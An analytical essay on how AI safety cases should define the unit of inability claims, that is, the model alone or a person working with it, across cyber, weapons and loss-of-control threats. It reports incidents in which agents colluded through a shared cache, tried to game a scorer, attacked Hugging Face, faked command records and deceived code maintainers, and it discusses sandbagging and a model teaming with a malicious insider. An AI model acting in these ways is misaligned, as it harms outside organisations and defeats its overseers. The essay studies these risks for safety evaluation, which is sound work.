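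A year later, AISI's test on its Zero Energy network came much closer to removing the human altogether. The simulated company does sensitive commercial research, and its network has separate corporate, management and research sections. The models started on a machine that could reach the network but had no login for it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI gave them only an objective, which was to obtain the stored, scrambled password of the research section's administrator. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

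At that price, the data analyst in the template by Goemans and colleagues, who has $1,000 to spend, could pay for five runs. The analyst would also need a machine with a route to the target, a scaffold and a version of the model without its cyber safeguards, all of which AISI's testers provided. None of this calls for much skill in breaking into networks, though an unrestricted model might be hard to get.

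When an operator supplies only a goal, a team-level test and a model-alone test measure the same thing, because the operator adds nothing to the model's success rate. Ranking attackers by skill is then much less useful. A disgruntled worker who cannot code and an apprentice with three years' experience would type much the same prompt, and would differ mainly in money, access and motive. For anyone who could not have broken in without help, the model's entire success rate is uplift.

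The two tests lead to different conclusions once the operator steers the model. According to Zorz, AISI expects that human steering could improve the results, but it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

The test conditions also limit what the result shows about real networks. Zero Energy had a well-built network with automated protection on its machines, but it had no security team, and no human or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off a set of Windows security features, including one that protects stored passwords, and the software lacked recent patches. The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

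One flaw in the test is more relevant to the choice of unit. A mistake in the router's settings let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. An employee could give a model much the same advantage, on purpose or by accident, so the result is better evidence about a model that somebody has let in than about one attacking from outside.

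### Harm that no person intended

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a benchmark called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called the flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, describes how the test turned into an attack on Hugging Face.

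The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes, but they all installed software from the same internal repository, and some discovered they could leave messages for each other in its cache. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting anything. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they set out to learn how it worked.

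That search led them to Hugging Face. One agent found working login details exposed on the internet, and later discovered that a malicious dataset could make the company's servers return unrelated data. Hundreds of agents then joined in, and one ran its own code on the servers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

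No person wanted the agents to carry out this attack. Their instructions limited them to the specified flaw, and METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Fortune (2026) reported, from OpenAI's own account, that the company did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. This is misalignment by Shah and colleagues' definition.

The assumption that no human helps fits fairly well. People did supply the impossible tasks, the shared repository and the exposed login details, but none of them meant to further the attack, and a model in ordinary use would encounter similar things. The assumption that humans oppose the model fits badly, because nobody at OpenAI was trying to stop an attack they did not know about. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that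 they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

A safety case about whether a model can get past human overseers would therefore have examined a situation that hardly arose. The ability was still relevant, because some agents learned to make their records show one command while they ran another. More than 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained such fakes. All the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but the same technique would be useful against a human reviewer.

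"The model alone" also poorly describes 700 agents working together. METR judges that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached by itself. In some experiments, an agent had to risk failing its own task so that others could learn from the result. One agent acted as an organiser and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Other copies of the model gave much of the instruction that a human operator would normally give. A test of one agent in a sealed sandbox would not have shown any of this, so anyone who claims that a model alone cannot do something should state how many copies the claim covers and whether they can communicate.

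These figures are estimates. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more transcripts than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They caught it making errors and expect there are others. The main events are much less doubtful than the exact counts.

Such a group of agents need not be misaligned to pose a threat. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says in its security lessons that hostile actors may adopt autonomous groups of attacking agents. A criminal who did so would supply a goal and pay for the computing power. The threat would then be classed as misuse, but the agents would still do the planning and the hacking, so a developer would need much the same test to find out whether they could.

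### A model that gets people to help it

A misaligned model does not have to do everything itself if it can get people to act for it. Deception is the best documented way to do this. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation in July 2026 that gave agents access to the open internet. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), reports 19 instances. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

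Noqta, a technology site, reports that the agents invented identities and tried to manipulate people into helping, although nobody had instructed them to. One agent submitted malicious code to a software project, but the maintainer rejected it. Another person, who was reviewing the code in public, did run it, which gave the agent part of the help it had tried to get. The reviewer happened to run it in an isolated sandbox, which prevented any damage. AISI found that the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

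During the attack on Hugging Face, an agent used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to a private code repository and gave the change an innocent-sounding description. Greenblatt treats this as representative of the most severe deception of humans the investigators found. The agents put more effort into persuading each other than into deceiving humans. Some acted as recruiters, pressing agents with little budget left to sacrifice their own tasks for the group.

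The evidence on payment and sympathy is older and less informative about misaligned models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 (2023) describes a staged test involving only one small job, in which the model got a worker on the odd-jobs marketplace TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who believed that the company's LaMDA model was sentient, invited a lawyer to represent it. His case shows that a person may act on a model's behalf out of sympathy, but nobody showed that LaMDA was pursuing any goal.

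Help obtained this way still counts as the model's own ability, but testing that ability requires people. Their role differs from that of participants in an uplift trial, who want the task to succeed and use the model as well as they can. A maintainer who receives disguised malicious code does not share that goal and would refuse the code if they understood it. The evaluator has to measure how often such people go along with the model.

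Even a low acceptance rate could be enough. If one maintainer in a hundred would accept the code, a model that approached 200 of them would have about an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.866). This assumes the maintainers decide independently. One might warn the others, so a test should also record how often people report the attempt.

Unlike the deceived maintainer, who does not know the model's goal, a person who knows it and helps anyway is a willing partner. The two form a team in which the person may have the lesser role.

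### An insider and a model with aims of its own

A malicious employee and a misaligned model could each supply what the other lacks. The employee has passwords and knows who checks what, while the model works fast and may be the better programmer. One theft could serve both even if their aims differed, for example if the employee wanted money and the model was trying to get a copy of itself outside the company.

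Google DeepMind assesses dangerous capabilities under misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. *Lessons from External Review*, written by reviewers of the company's scheming safety case, points out that combinations such as misuse with misalignment fall outside all three categories. The objection is sound, because a model could pass the tests in each category and still be dangerous when the threats combine. Misuse tests usually assume that the model does what the person asks and has no plans of its own, while misalignment tests usually assume that nobody inside the company is helping it.

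Barrett and colleagues define the adversary that code checks at RobotCorp, an imaginary robot maker, must withstand. The adversary programs at least as well as the company's best reviewer, has read the whole codebase and can spread an attack over any number of separate changes. But it cannot alter the system that runs the checks or the log that links each change to an approved request. An employee with administrator rights could give the adversary access to both, and the evidence that the checks work would then no longer apply.

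In the same study, Barrett and colleagues had trouble classifying such a threat. They give half of RobotCorp's overall limit, or 1 in 20,000, to harm involving human malice, which they leave to a separate misuse safety case. Scheming has its own limit of 1 in 40,000. To avoid counting a scenario twice, they assign any scenario with several causes to the branch for its dominant cause, but they acknowledge that they have not tested this rule on hybrid threats.

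I would be surprising if the rule survived such a test unchanged.

An attack that needs both the employee's access and the model's skill would fail without either one, so neither cause is dominant. But the branch to which the threat is assigned can determine whether the safety case holds. A hybrid threat with a probability of 1 in 30,000 would fit within the allowance for human malice but exceed the allowance for scheming. RobotCorp could shift some allowance between the branches, but the tests in either branch would still rest on an assumption that is false for this threat.

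Barrett and colleagues found further gaps when they compared RobotCorp's case with the UK National Protective Security Authority's guidance on human insiders, which they used because a scheming AI somewhat resembles a disloyal employee. RobotCorp's case did not consider that the AI might influence employees for the worse, make a malicious employee more skilled, or give another hostile party access to the company's systems or data. Barrett and colleagues had left misuse to the separate safety case, which they think is reasonable for a research exercise. They write that in a real project the omission might mean the team had chosen the wrong risks to focus on.

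The evidence is limited because RobotCorp is fictional, its safety case is unfinished, and the people who found the gaps also wrote the case. It can't establish how common such threats are, but it shows that a team experienced in safety engineering can miss a threat when each of two documents covers only half of it.

The guidance treats capability, opportunity and motivation as necessary for a malicious act. A lone human insider must have all three, but with an employee and a model, the employee might supply the opportunity, the model the capability and either of them the motivation.

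### A mixed category or a record of contributions

The threats divide the work between people and models in quite different ways:

| Threat | Who means harm | What people contribute | What the model contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | The operators | Targets, software to run the model, a few decisions | Most of the hacking |
| Attack from a goal alone | The operator | A goal, money, a route to the target | The whole intrusion |
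| Hugging Face break-in | No person | Impossible tasks, shared software, exposed logins | Planning, coordination and hacking |
| Deceived code reviewer | No person | Running or accepting the code | The code and the cover story |
| Insider with a misaligned model | Both | Access, knowledge of the checks | Skill, speed and perhaps the plan |

One response is to keep the two labels and add a mixed category for threats in which a person and a model both mean harm. This would close the gap the reviewers found at DeepMind, and it would require little extra work because existing misuse and misalignment tests could stay as they are. It also keeps a useful distinction, since background checks and account bans work on hostile people, while retraining works only on models.

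However, only the insider belongs in the new category. The espionage campaign and the attack from a goal alone would still count as misuse, and the Hugging Face break-in and the deceived reviewer would still count as misalignment. An evaluator going by these labels would still choose an uplift trial for an operator who adds nothing, and a test without people for a model that works by deceiving them. Even for insiders, "mixed" is too vague to determine which test to run, because an employee who only hands over a password contributes much less than one who works with the model for months.

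An evaluator can instead drop the labels "misuse" and "misalignment" and write down, for each scenario, who sets the goal, who provides access, who has the necessary knowledge, who pays, who carries out each step and who tries to stop it. The choice of test follows fairly directly from the answers. If people contribute only a goal, the evaluator can test the model in automated runs. If they also contribute a password, those runs should start with one. If a person works alongside the model, the evaluator needs an uplift trial, and if the model has to deceive someone, the evaluator needs a trial with unsuspecting participants.

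The obvious drawback is the number of scenarios, since six entries that could each name a person, a model or both give 3^6 = 729 combinations. Most of them don't need a separate test, because failure with generous help is evidence that the model would also fail with less. For example, a model that fails even with an administrator's password would probably also fail if it first had to trick somebody into revealing it.

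A record of contributions also goes out of date. In April 2026 a model completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time, and by December two models had compromised Zero Energy when given only a goal. A developer who copied the division of work from the 2025 espionage campaign would have assigned people decisions that a newer model might be able to make itself. The record should therefore list what each party could contribute, and the developer should revise it with every new model.

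The record should include who means harm, along with who has the password and who does the work, because intent affects how well the parties work together. A model with aims of its own might withhold help from an insider whose plan does not suit it, or lie to the insider about what its code does. It might also do more than an obedient model would, by proposing a theft that the insider had never considered. An uplift trial with a cooperative model would miss both possibilities.

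## Which unit do company frameworks and the EU code use?

Developers seldom choose the unit of an inability claim separately for each model. Before a release, they compare the model with capability thresholds that they set in advance. Each threshold describes a party that could cause serious harm, either the model alone or a person using it. A developer who reports that a model falls below a threshold is therefore making an inability claim about that party.

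### The EU code's list of risks

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents a voluntary code, written by independent experts, that these companies can follow to show compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed it. In the code's chapter on safety and security, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list four risks that every signatory must assess:

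- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, with the same phrase about barriers.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.
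- **Loss of control:** "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

The weapons and cyber risks call for team-level claims, because enabling an attack means helping someone else carry it out. Lowering barriers also implies a comparison with what people could do without the model, but the definitions don't specify which other tools they would have. A company can't rule out either risk by testing only novices, because both definitions also cover a significant increase in the impact attackers achieve, and a model could make skilled attackers far more destructive without helping novices.

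The cyber definition is less clear-cut than the weapons one. Its examples include automatically finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, which a model might do without help, so an evaluator could reasonably start with automated tests even though the risk concerns attackers.

The loss-of-control definition describes an outcome without specifying who causes it. Most of the causes that Samwald and colleagues list are traits of the model, such as misalignment, deception and self-replication, which fits a model-alone claim. But an employee who deliberately helped a model copy itself out of the company would produce the same outcome, and the definition does not exclude this case. The chapter's glossary is more explicit about such pairs, defining insider threats as hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources. A signatory's security staff therefore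 have to consider threats from employees and models together, while its evaluators work from a list that mostly separates them.

### What Appendix 3.2 settles

Appendix 3.2 of the chapter, on elicitation, requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, including sandbagging, during tests. At a minimum, their testers must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the risk scenario, and the test must match the context in which the company expects the model to operate, for example by providing equivalent scaffolds and tools.

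For misuse, this ties the strength of the test to a particular attacker. A company whose scenario involves a state cannot rely on testers who prompt the model as a hobbyist would. However, Samwald and colleagues refer only to the attacker's skill at getting performance out of the model. A data analyst planning a cyberattack also contributes time and judgement, and can fix some of the model's mistakes. A company could match the analyst's prompting in an automated test without having a person work with the model.

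The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight companies' published practices with the code, paraphrases the requirement as matching "the capabilities of potential misuse actors". This is broader than the wording of the appendix. Under the paraphrase, a company worried about trained biologists would have to test the model with trained biologists, which would be a better rule for team-level claims.

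A loss-of-control scenario usually has no misuse actor to match, so the unit to test depends mostly on the requirement about context. That requirement largely settles which tools to include. A signatory must account for the integrations it plans or is considering, and for those people already use with similar models, if it knows about them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. Samwald and colleagues define "use" to include use by the company itself, so a company that uses a model for programming has to test it with a programmer's tools.

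The minimum requirements leave several other conditions open:

- **Tools the model obtains for itself.** A context that the company expects will not include an account that the model sets up without permission.
- **The number of copies.** The chapter lists parallel operation and interactions between AI systems as sources of risk, but a signatory could meet the minimum on elicitation by testing one agent at a time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face succeeded partly by working together.
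- **Human overseers.** Code reviewers and monitors are part of the expected context too. A company that leaves them in the test is measuring control, and one that removes them is measuring inability.

The broader duty to minimise under-elicitation narrows these gaps. A company that tests a single isolated agent but intends to run thousands is arguably under-eliciting. Evaluators must also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations, which removes the effect of the model's trained refusals from the result but not the effect of the company's code review. The remaining gaps depend on the risk scenarios, which signatories write themselves in as much detail as they judge appropriate. A signatory could therefore comply with Appendix 3.2 and still leave the human side of a loss-of-control claim undefined.

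### A shortcut based on benchmarks

The code also lets a signatory use test results from the model alone to draw a conclusion about the risk when people use it. Signatories normally need independent outside evaluators, but they can do without them for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk.

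Lightweight benchmarks normally test a model by itself. Suppose two models each answer 60% of a set of virology questions correctly, but the newer one notices when a novice has left out an important fact and asks for it. The novice does better with the newer model despite the equal scores. The company would lose the shortcut only if it knew about this difference and recognised that it mattered. This weakness is smaller for loss of control because nobody has to draw the answers out of the model, although short benchmarks may still miss what a model can do over a long task.

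### The companies' thresholds

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability threshold describes something that a model could "help someone do or might be able to do on its own". At High, the first of two levels, a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards before deploying it. At Critical, the model creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during development. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but in September 2026 it was still applying the same cyber thresholds.

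Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 2026, has no comparable pair of levels. Each of its thresholds marks a point at which Anthropic believes the whole industry needs stronger protections. Google DeepMind divides its thresholds among misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment.

| Threshold | What the wording describes | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Assistance to "novice" actors | Person with the model |
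| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Enabling an expert, or a full production cycle "without human intervention" | Either |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale operations, including by automating attacks | Mostly the model alone |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Exploits "without human intervention", or novel attacks from a high-level goal | Model alone |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | The equivalent of a good assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Staff with the model |
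| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | Fully automated AI research | Model alone, or the whole company |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | Help for people with "basic technical backgrounds" | Person with the model |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | What a well-resourced team could do "using the model" | Team with the model |
| Anthropic, misaligned systems | Sabotage by AI systems with trust and access | Model in its workplace |
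| Anthropic, automated research | Replacing its researchers, or doubling the pace of progress | Model alone, or the whole company |
| Google DeepMind, misuse | An actor's ability "relative to existing tools" | Person with the model |
| Google DeepMind, misalignment | A model that could undermine human control | Model alone |

The biological thresholds are the clearest team-level claims, and two of them use a baseline from a fixed year. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares its well-resourced team with the same kind of team in a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, a company could clear each release in a series because it adds only a little to a novice's chances. The practical drawback is that an evaluator in late 2026 has to recruit people and keep them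 away from several years of ordinary software.

### Substituting for a specialist

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is stricter than a measure of uplift in one way and looser in another. A model reaches the threshold if it can replace one of the small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds of people, whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. That team has millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes.

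Such a team might have a 1% chance of success by itself, 20% with a specialist and 8% with the model. The model multiplies the team's chances by eight but does not replace the specialist. A stronger team might start at 15% and reach 20% with either the specialist or the model. In that case the model replaces the specialist, although it multiplies the team's chances by only 1.33.

An ordinary uplift trial would therefore give the wrong result in both cases. The evaluator also needs a group that works with a specialist, and people with that expertise are scarce by definition. Comparing the model directly with specialists on separate tasks would be much easier, but the evaluator would then also have to defend the claim that the team could use the model's advice as well as a colleague's.

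### A threshold that depends on trust

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems covers AI that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge. Anthropic describes the thresholds on its list as capability or usage thresholds, and this one is both. Two copies of the same model could fall on opposite sides of it if one answered customers' questions and the other helped train its own successor.

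The usage part makes sense as a description of danger, because a model with no access to anything important has little to sabotage. It also means a company can cross the threshold by giving an old model new permissions, so a claim to be below it is not purely an inability claim. Anthropic adds that the system might carry out the sabotage "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently". "Deliberately" could include direction by a person who wants the sabotage to happen, although the heading mentions only misalignment.

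The argument that Anthropic recommends at this threshold also depends partly on people. At first it may rest mainly on the model's limited abilities. Later it could include tests showing that the model cannot carry out irreversible sabotage, which Anthropic says would generally mean unnoticed sabotage. As with Google DeepMind's claim about stealth, a model might become capable of such sabotage because its overseers grew careless.

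### Thresholds that change unit from one level to the next

In all three areas OpenAI tracks, the human's part shrinks or disappears between High and Critical. The change is most obvious for biological and chemical weapons, where High concerns a novice, while Critical concerns either an expert who develops a highly dangerous new threat with the model's help or a model that completes the entire engineering or synthesis cycle using tools and equipment, without a human.

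A model reaches Critical by meeting either condition, so a developer who claims that a model is below Critical has to rule out both. That requires evidence about experts and about a model with laboratory equipment, which neither a trial with novices nor an automated quiz provides.

A model below the High level is also not necessarily below Critical. For example, a model that could run a fully automated laboratory from start to finish might give little help to a novice who has no such laboratory and struggles to follow written instructions. This is unlikely, since a model with that much knowledge would probably be a good teacher too. Still, when the unit changes between levels, a developer should test the higher level directly instead of inferring the result from the lower one.

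For cyberattacks, OpenAI names no kind of attacker at either level, and both thresholds emphasise automation, but it applies them to both misuse and misalignment. A model rated High needs safeguards against misuse before outside deployment, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of how it rated that model Critical, also covers both malicious people using the model and the model itself taking unauthorised actions.

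A single model-alone threshold can cover both misuse and misalignment for models that reach it, since a criminal with the same access could run such a model. But a model that needed a skilled attacker to correct it twice a day could fall short of Critical and still produce many of the same attacks. OpenAI would probably place it at High, whose wording about bottlenecks is broad enough to include it. OpenAI would then need safeguards before releasing the model, but would not have to meet Critical's stricter requirements for development.

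OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement use different units, even though none of them involves an attacker. A model reaches High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to what those researchers could do in 2024. One way to reach Critical is to build an agent that is better than any human research scientist, which is a test of the model alone. The other is for the company to achieve a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months, which measures the combined output of its people, models and computers.

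A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, criticises the measure of pace as too slow and too vague. Seven months at five times the 2024 pace would amount to almost three years of progress before the threshold took effect. The post also points out that OpenAI has not precisely defined a generation of improvement. It proposes stopping development once a model can succeed half the time at tasks that take people two months, as measured by METR and judged by an independent body. That threshold would be easier to check and would probably give earlier warning, but it measures the model rather than the company, so it would miss any acceleration that came from researchers and models working well together.

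Anthropic's threshold for automated research is similar. A model reaches it either by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or by plausibly contributing to a doubling in the rate of AI progress. A doubling is a smaller increase than the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's threshold, although the companies define progress differently.

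### Does the reported evidence match?

OpenAI's evidence for rating GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity mostly fits the model-alone threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for exploiting known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, a widely used engine for running web code. Astra did much better on this set than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during that test it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

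The threshold covers discovering flaws as well as exploiting them, so exploiting a known flaw is only part of what it describes. The rest of the evidence came from tests led by experts. Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

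OpenAI did not state in that account how much the experts guided the model. It also paraphrased the threshold's "without human intervention" as "without a person guiding each step", which is weaker. If an expert corrected the model at five of a hundred steps, the run would satisfy the paraphrase but not the threshold. Expert help could only have made OpenAI more likely to rate the model Critical, so the mismatch is not dangerous here. AISI's later network test, in which Astra received only an objective, comes closer to the framework's wording.

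After OpenAI gave up the inability claim, it needed separate evidence on misuse and misalignment. For misuse, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For misalignment, it gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks, with an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. These results measure what the model is inclined to do, so connecting them to safety requires a different kind of argument from an inability claim.

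Google DeepMind's evidence for Gemini 2.5 Pro is also narrower than its misalignment threshold because the company tested only the language model, as outside reviewers of its safety case found. If the company expected to use the model with scaffolding and tools, testing it without them would fall below the minimum in Appendix 3.2 of the EU code, which calls for equivalent scaffolding and tool access in tests.

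The match is harder to judge for Anthropic, which says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It leaves that reasoning to its published Risk Reports. Most of the transcripts in the review of Claude Mythos Preview for sandbagging came from biological tasks, which suggests that at least some of Anthropic's biological evidence consists of records of the model at work. But its biological thresholds concern what people can do with the model's help, so these records support a claim about the thresholds only with a further argument about the people.

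Even the way an evaluator counts successes can assume something about the user. The Future of Life Institute records the use of pass@5 scores in weapons-related tests, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that is right in 20% of independent attempts would score about 67% (1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.672). An expert who can recognise the right answer would benefit from all five attempts, but a novice who picks one at random would still be right only 20% of the time. A pass@5 score therefore suits a threshold about a skilled team better than one about novices, for whom it errs on the side of caution by overestimating how useful the model's answers are.

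## Can one safety case combine team-level and model-alone claims?

A company makes one decision about whether to release a model, but its evidence may concern several units. It might have an uplift trial for biological weapons, automated runs for cyberattacks, and tests of the model alone for loss of control. To reach one conclusion, the company could state every claim about the same unit, write a separate safety case for each kind of threat, or write one case in which each branch states its own unit.

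### How the cyber template divides overall risk

Goemans and colleagues place their cyber argument inside a larger safety case, which they sketch but do not develop. The larger case has a top-level claim about the overall safety of the AI system. It has separate cases below that for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, with room for others. The sketch therefore already allows both team-level and model-alone claims, since the cyber argument is about people using the system and a loss-of-control argument would mostly be about the system itself.

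To combine these cases, the developer makes a side-claim that it has identified every major area of risk and that individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable total. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to support this claim with assessments by outside bodies, including governments, or with standard engineering methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow.

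Both halves of the side-claim need support. Suppose the limit on overall risk is 1% a year and the developer compares each area's risk with that limit. Five areas at 0.3% would all pass, although together they could add up to 1.5%. In a simpler example elsewhere in the paper, Goemans and colleagues assume that if each risk is acceptable, the total is too. That is fine for an illustration, but a real safety case would have to show it.

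Completeness is harder to show because the areas are of different kinds. Cyberattacks and weapons are ways of doing harm, whereas loss of control describes who is in charge. A model that breaks into a power company on its own initiative belongs under both cyberattacks and loss of control, but could easily be left out of both. Goemans and colleagues leave autonomous AI systems to further research, and whoever writes the loss-of-control case might assume that the cyber case covers hacking.

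### One unit throughout

Using one unit for every claim would make the results easy to compare and keep readers from mistaking evidence about a team for evidence about the model alone, but neither unit suits every claim. If every claim is about a team, the loss-of-control claim assumes a cooperative human who is not part of that threat. The result may also be too reassuring, because people working with a model sometimes do worse than the model alone. A developer who makes every claim about the model alone misses attackers who can make up for its weaknesses.

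A developer could try to avoid this choice by testing an expert and the model together, with the best tools, plenty of attempts and no opposition. If even this pair failed, the developer could reasonably infer that a novice with the model would fail too. The model alone would probably also fail, provided the expert had not hindered it.

Testing an expert and the model together is an efficient way to show that a weak model lacks a capability that experts also lack. But experts can already do many harmful things without AI. When the pair succeeds at one of those, the developer learns almost nothing about the model. The developer then needs an expert-only baseline for the misuse claim and a test of the model without the expert for the loss-of-control claim.

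### Separate safety cases

Kelly, in *Managing Complex Safety Cases*, describes splitting a system's safety case into cases for its subsystems as a common way to manage complexity. Splitting the case also lets an AI developer have biologists and security engineers each write about what they know, and keep details of weapons tests from people who only need to review its code checks.

Barrett and colleagues divided the work this way for RobotCorp, an imaginary robot maker. They left human malice to a misuse case and the AI coding agent's honest mistakes to another case, but wrote neither case. Malice has half of RobotCorp's overall risk allowance and mistakes have a quarter, so three quarters of the allowance depends on the unwritten cases.

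The misuse case would have to show that the probability of harm is below its share, 1 in 20,000, for the same agent over the same three months as the main case. It would also have to use the same definition of unacceptable harm, which is a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty. RobotCorp counts these harms over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. A misuse team that counted only harm during the three months could report a much lower figure that RobotCorp could not add to its total.

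Barrett and colleagues found this kind of mismatch when they considered using Google DeepMind's scheming safety case as a component. The outside reviewers used a threshold of $1 billion for severe harm, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. Evidence that a model cannot cause a $1 billion loss does not rule out a $20 million loss, which would still exceed RobotCorp's limit.

Risks in a single safety case can still add up to more than the limit. RobotCorp allots 1 in 40,000 to scheming, which could cause harm through the code of its robots or through the agent's direct actions on company systems. Barrett and colleagues have not yet divided this allowance between the two routes, but under their draft, the product code alone could use all of it. Any risk from the agent's direct actions would then take the total over the limit. This is easy to correct while the draft is unfinished, as long as somebody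 is responsible for adding up the parts.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers establish which part of the overall risk a safety case covers and how it fits with the developer's other cases. A reviewer who receives only the misuse case cannot do this. A developer can use separate cases, but it also needs a document in which it states what each case must show and checks that the cases fit together. Separate cases linked in this way differ little in practice from one case with several branches.

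### When engineers can join two arguments

Aviation engineers faced a similar problem when aircraft began to run many applications on shared computers, an arrangement called integrated modular avionics. If they wrote the safety case for one fixed configuration, changing any application might require them to reconsider the whole case. Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, proposed dividing the case into modules that engineers could replace separately.

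Each module has an interface that lists the claims it supports, the evidence and context it uses, and the claims it needs from other modules. Engineers can usefully join two modules if one supports a claim the other needs, but they must also check that the modules' evidence and context are consistent. In Kelly's example, one module assumes an operating temperature of 10–20°C and another assumes 20–30°C. Each argument may be sound by itself, but the combined argument would apply only at exactly 20°C, so it would be useless for a real aircraft.

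In Kelly's method, the engineers record each successful match in a contract. They can later rewrite a module without changing the others, as long as it still meets the contract's requirements for it.

*Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, describes a case study in which a group of aerospace companies tried to combine independently written safety case modules for an aircraft system. They found that the modules' contexts would almost never match exactly. One module might refer to operating system modes that another module's writers had never heard of. Fenn and colleagues therefore ask only that the contexts can all be true at the same time.

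Kelly's contract was a table, and the companies found no room in it to explain why one claim supports another. They replaced it with a short argument drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format for safety arguments. In their example, the safety of some applications depends on the computer preventing unwanted communication between them. The computer's module contains a claim that the computer keeps programs in separate partitions, but a note lower down restricts this claim to two partitions, p and q. The contract has to repeat the restriction, or a reader will think the claim covers every partition.

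A misuse claim and a loss-of-control claim are compatible, even though one assumes a human helper and the other assumes there is none, because these assumptions only state which situations each claim covers. "When a non-expert uses the model, the pair cannot do this" and "when nobody helps the model, it cannot do this" can both be true of the same model.

Assumptions about the model and its surroundings can conflict between branches. Suppose the misuse branch dismisses sandbagging because the model performs equally well for testers and attackers, while the loss-of-control branch includes a finding that the model holds back when it recognises a test. At least one of these claims is wrong. One branch can also depend on a claim from the other. For example, the misuse branch might leave out fine-tuning by criminals because they cannot obtain the model's weights. That depends partly on the model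 being unable to copy itself out of the company, which the loss-of-control branch covers. The contract should record this dependency.

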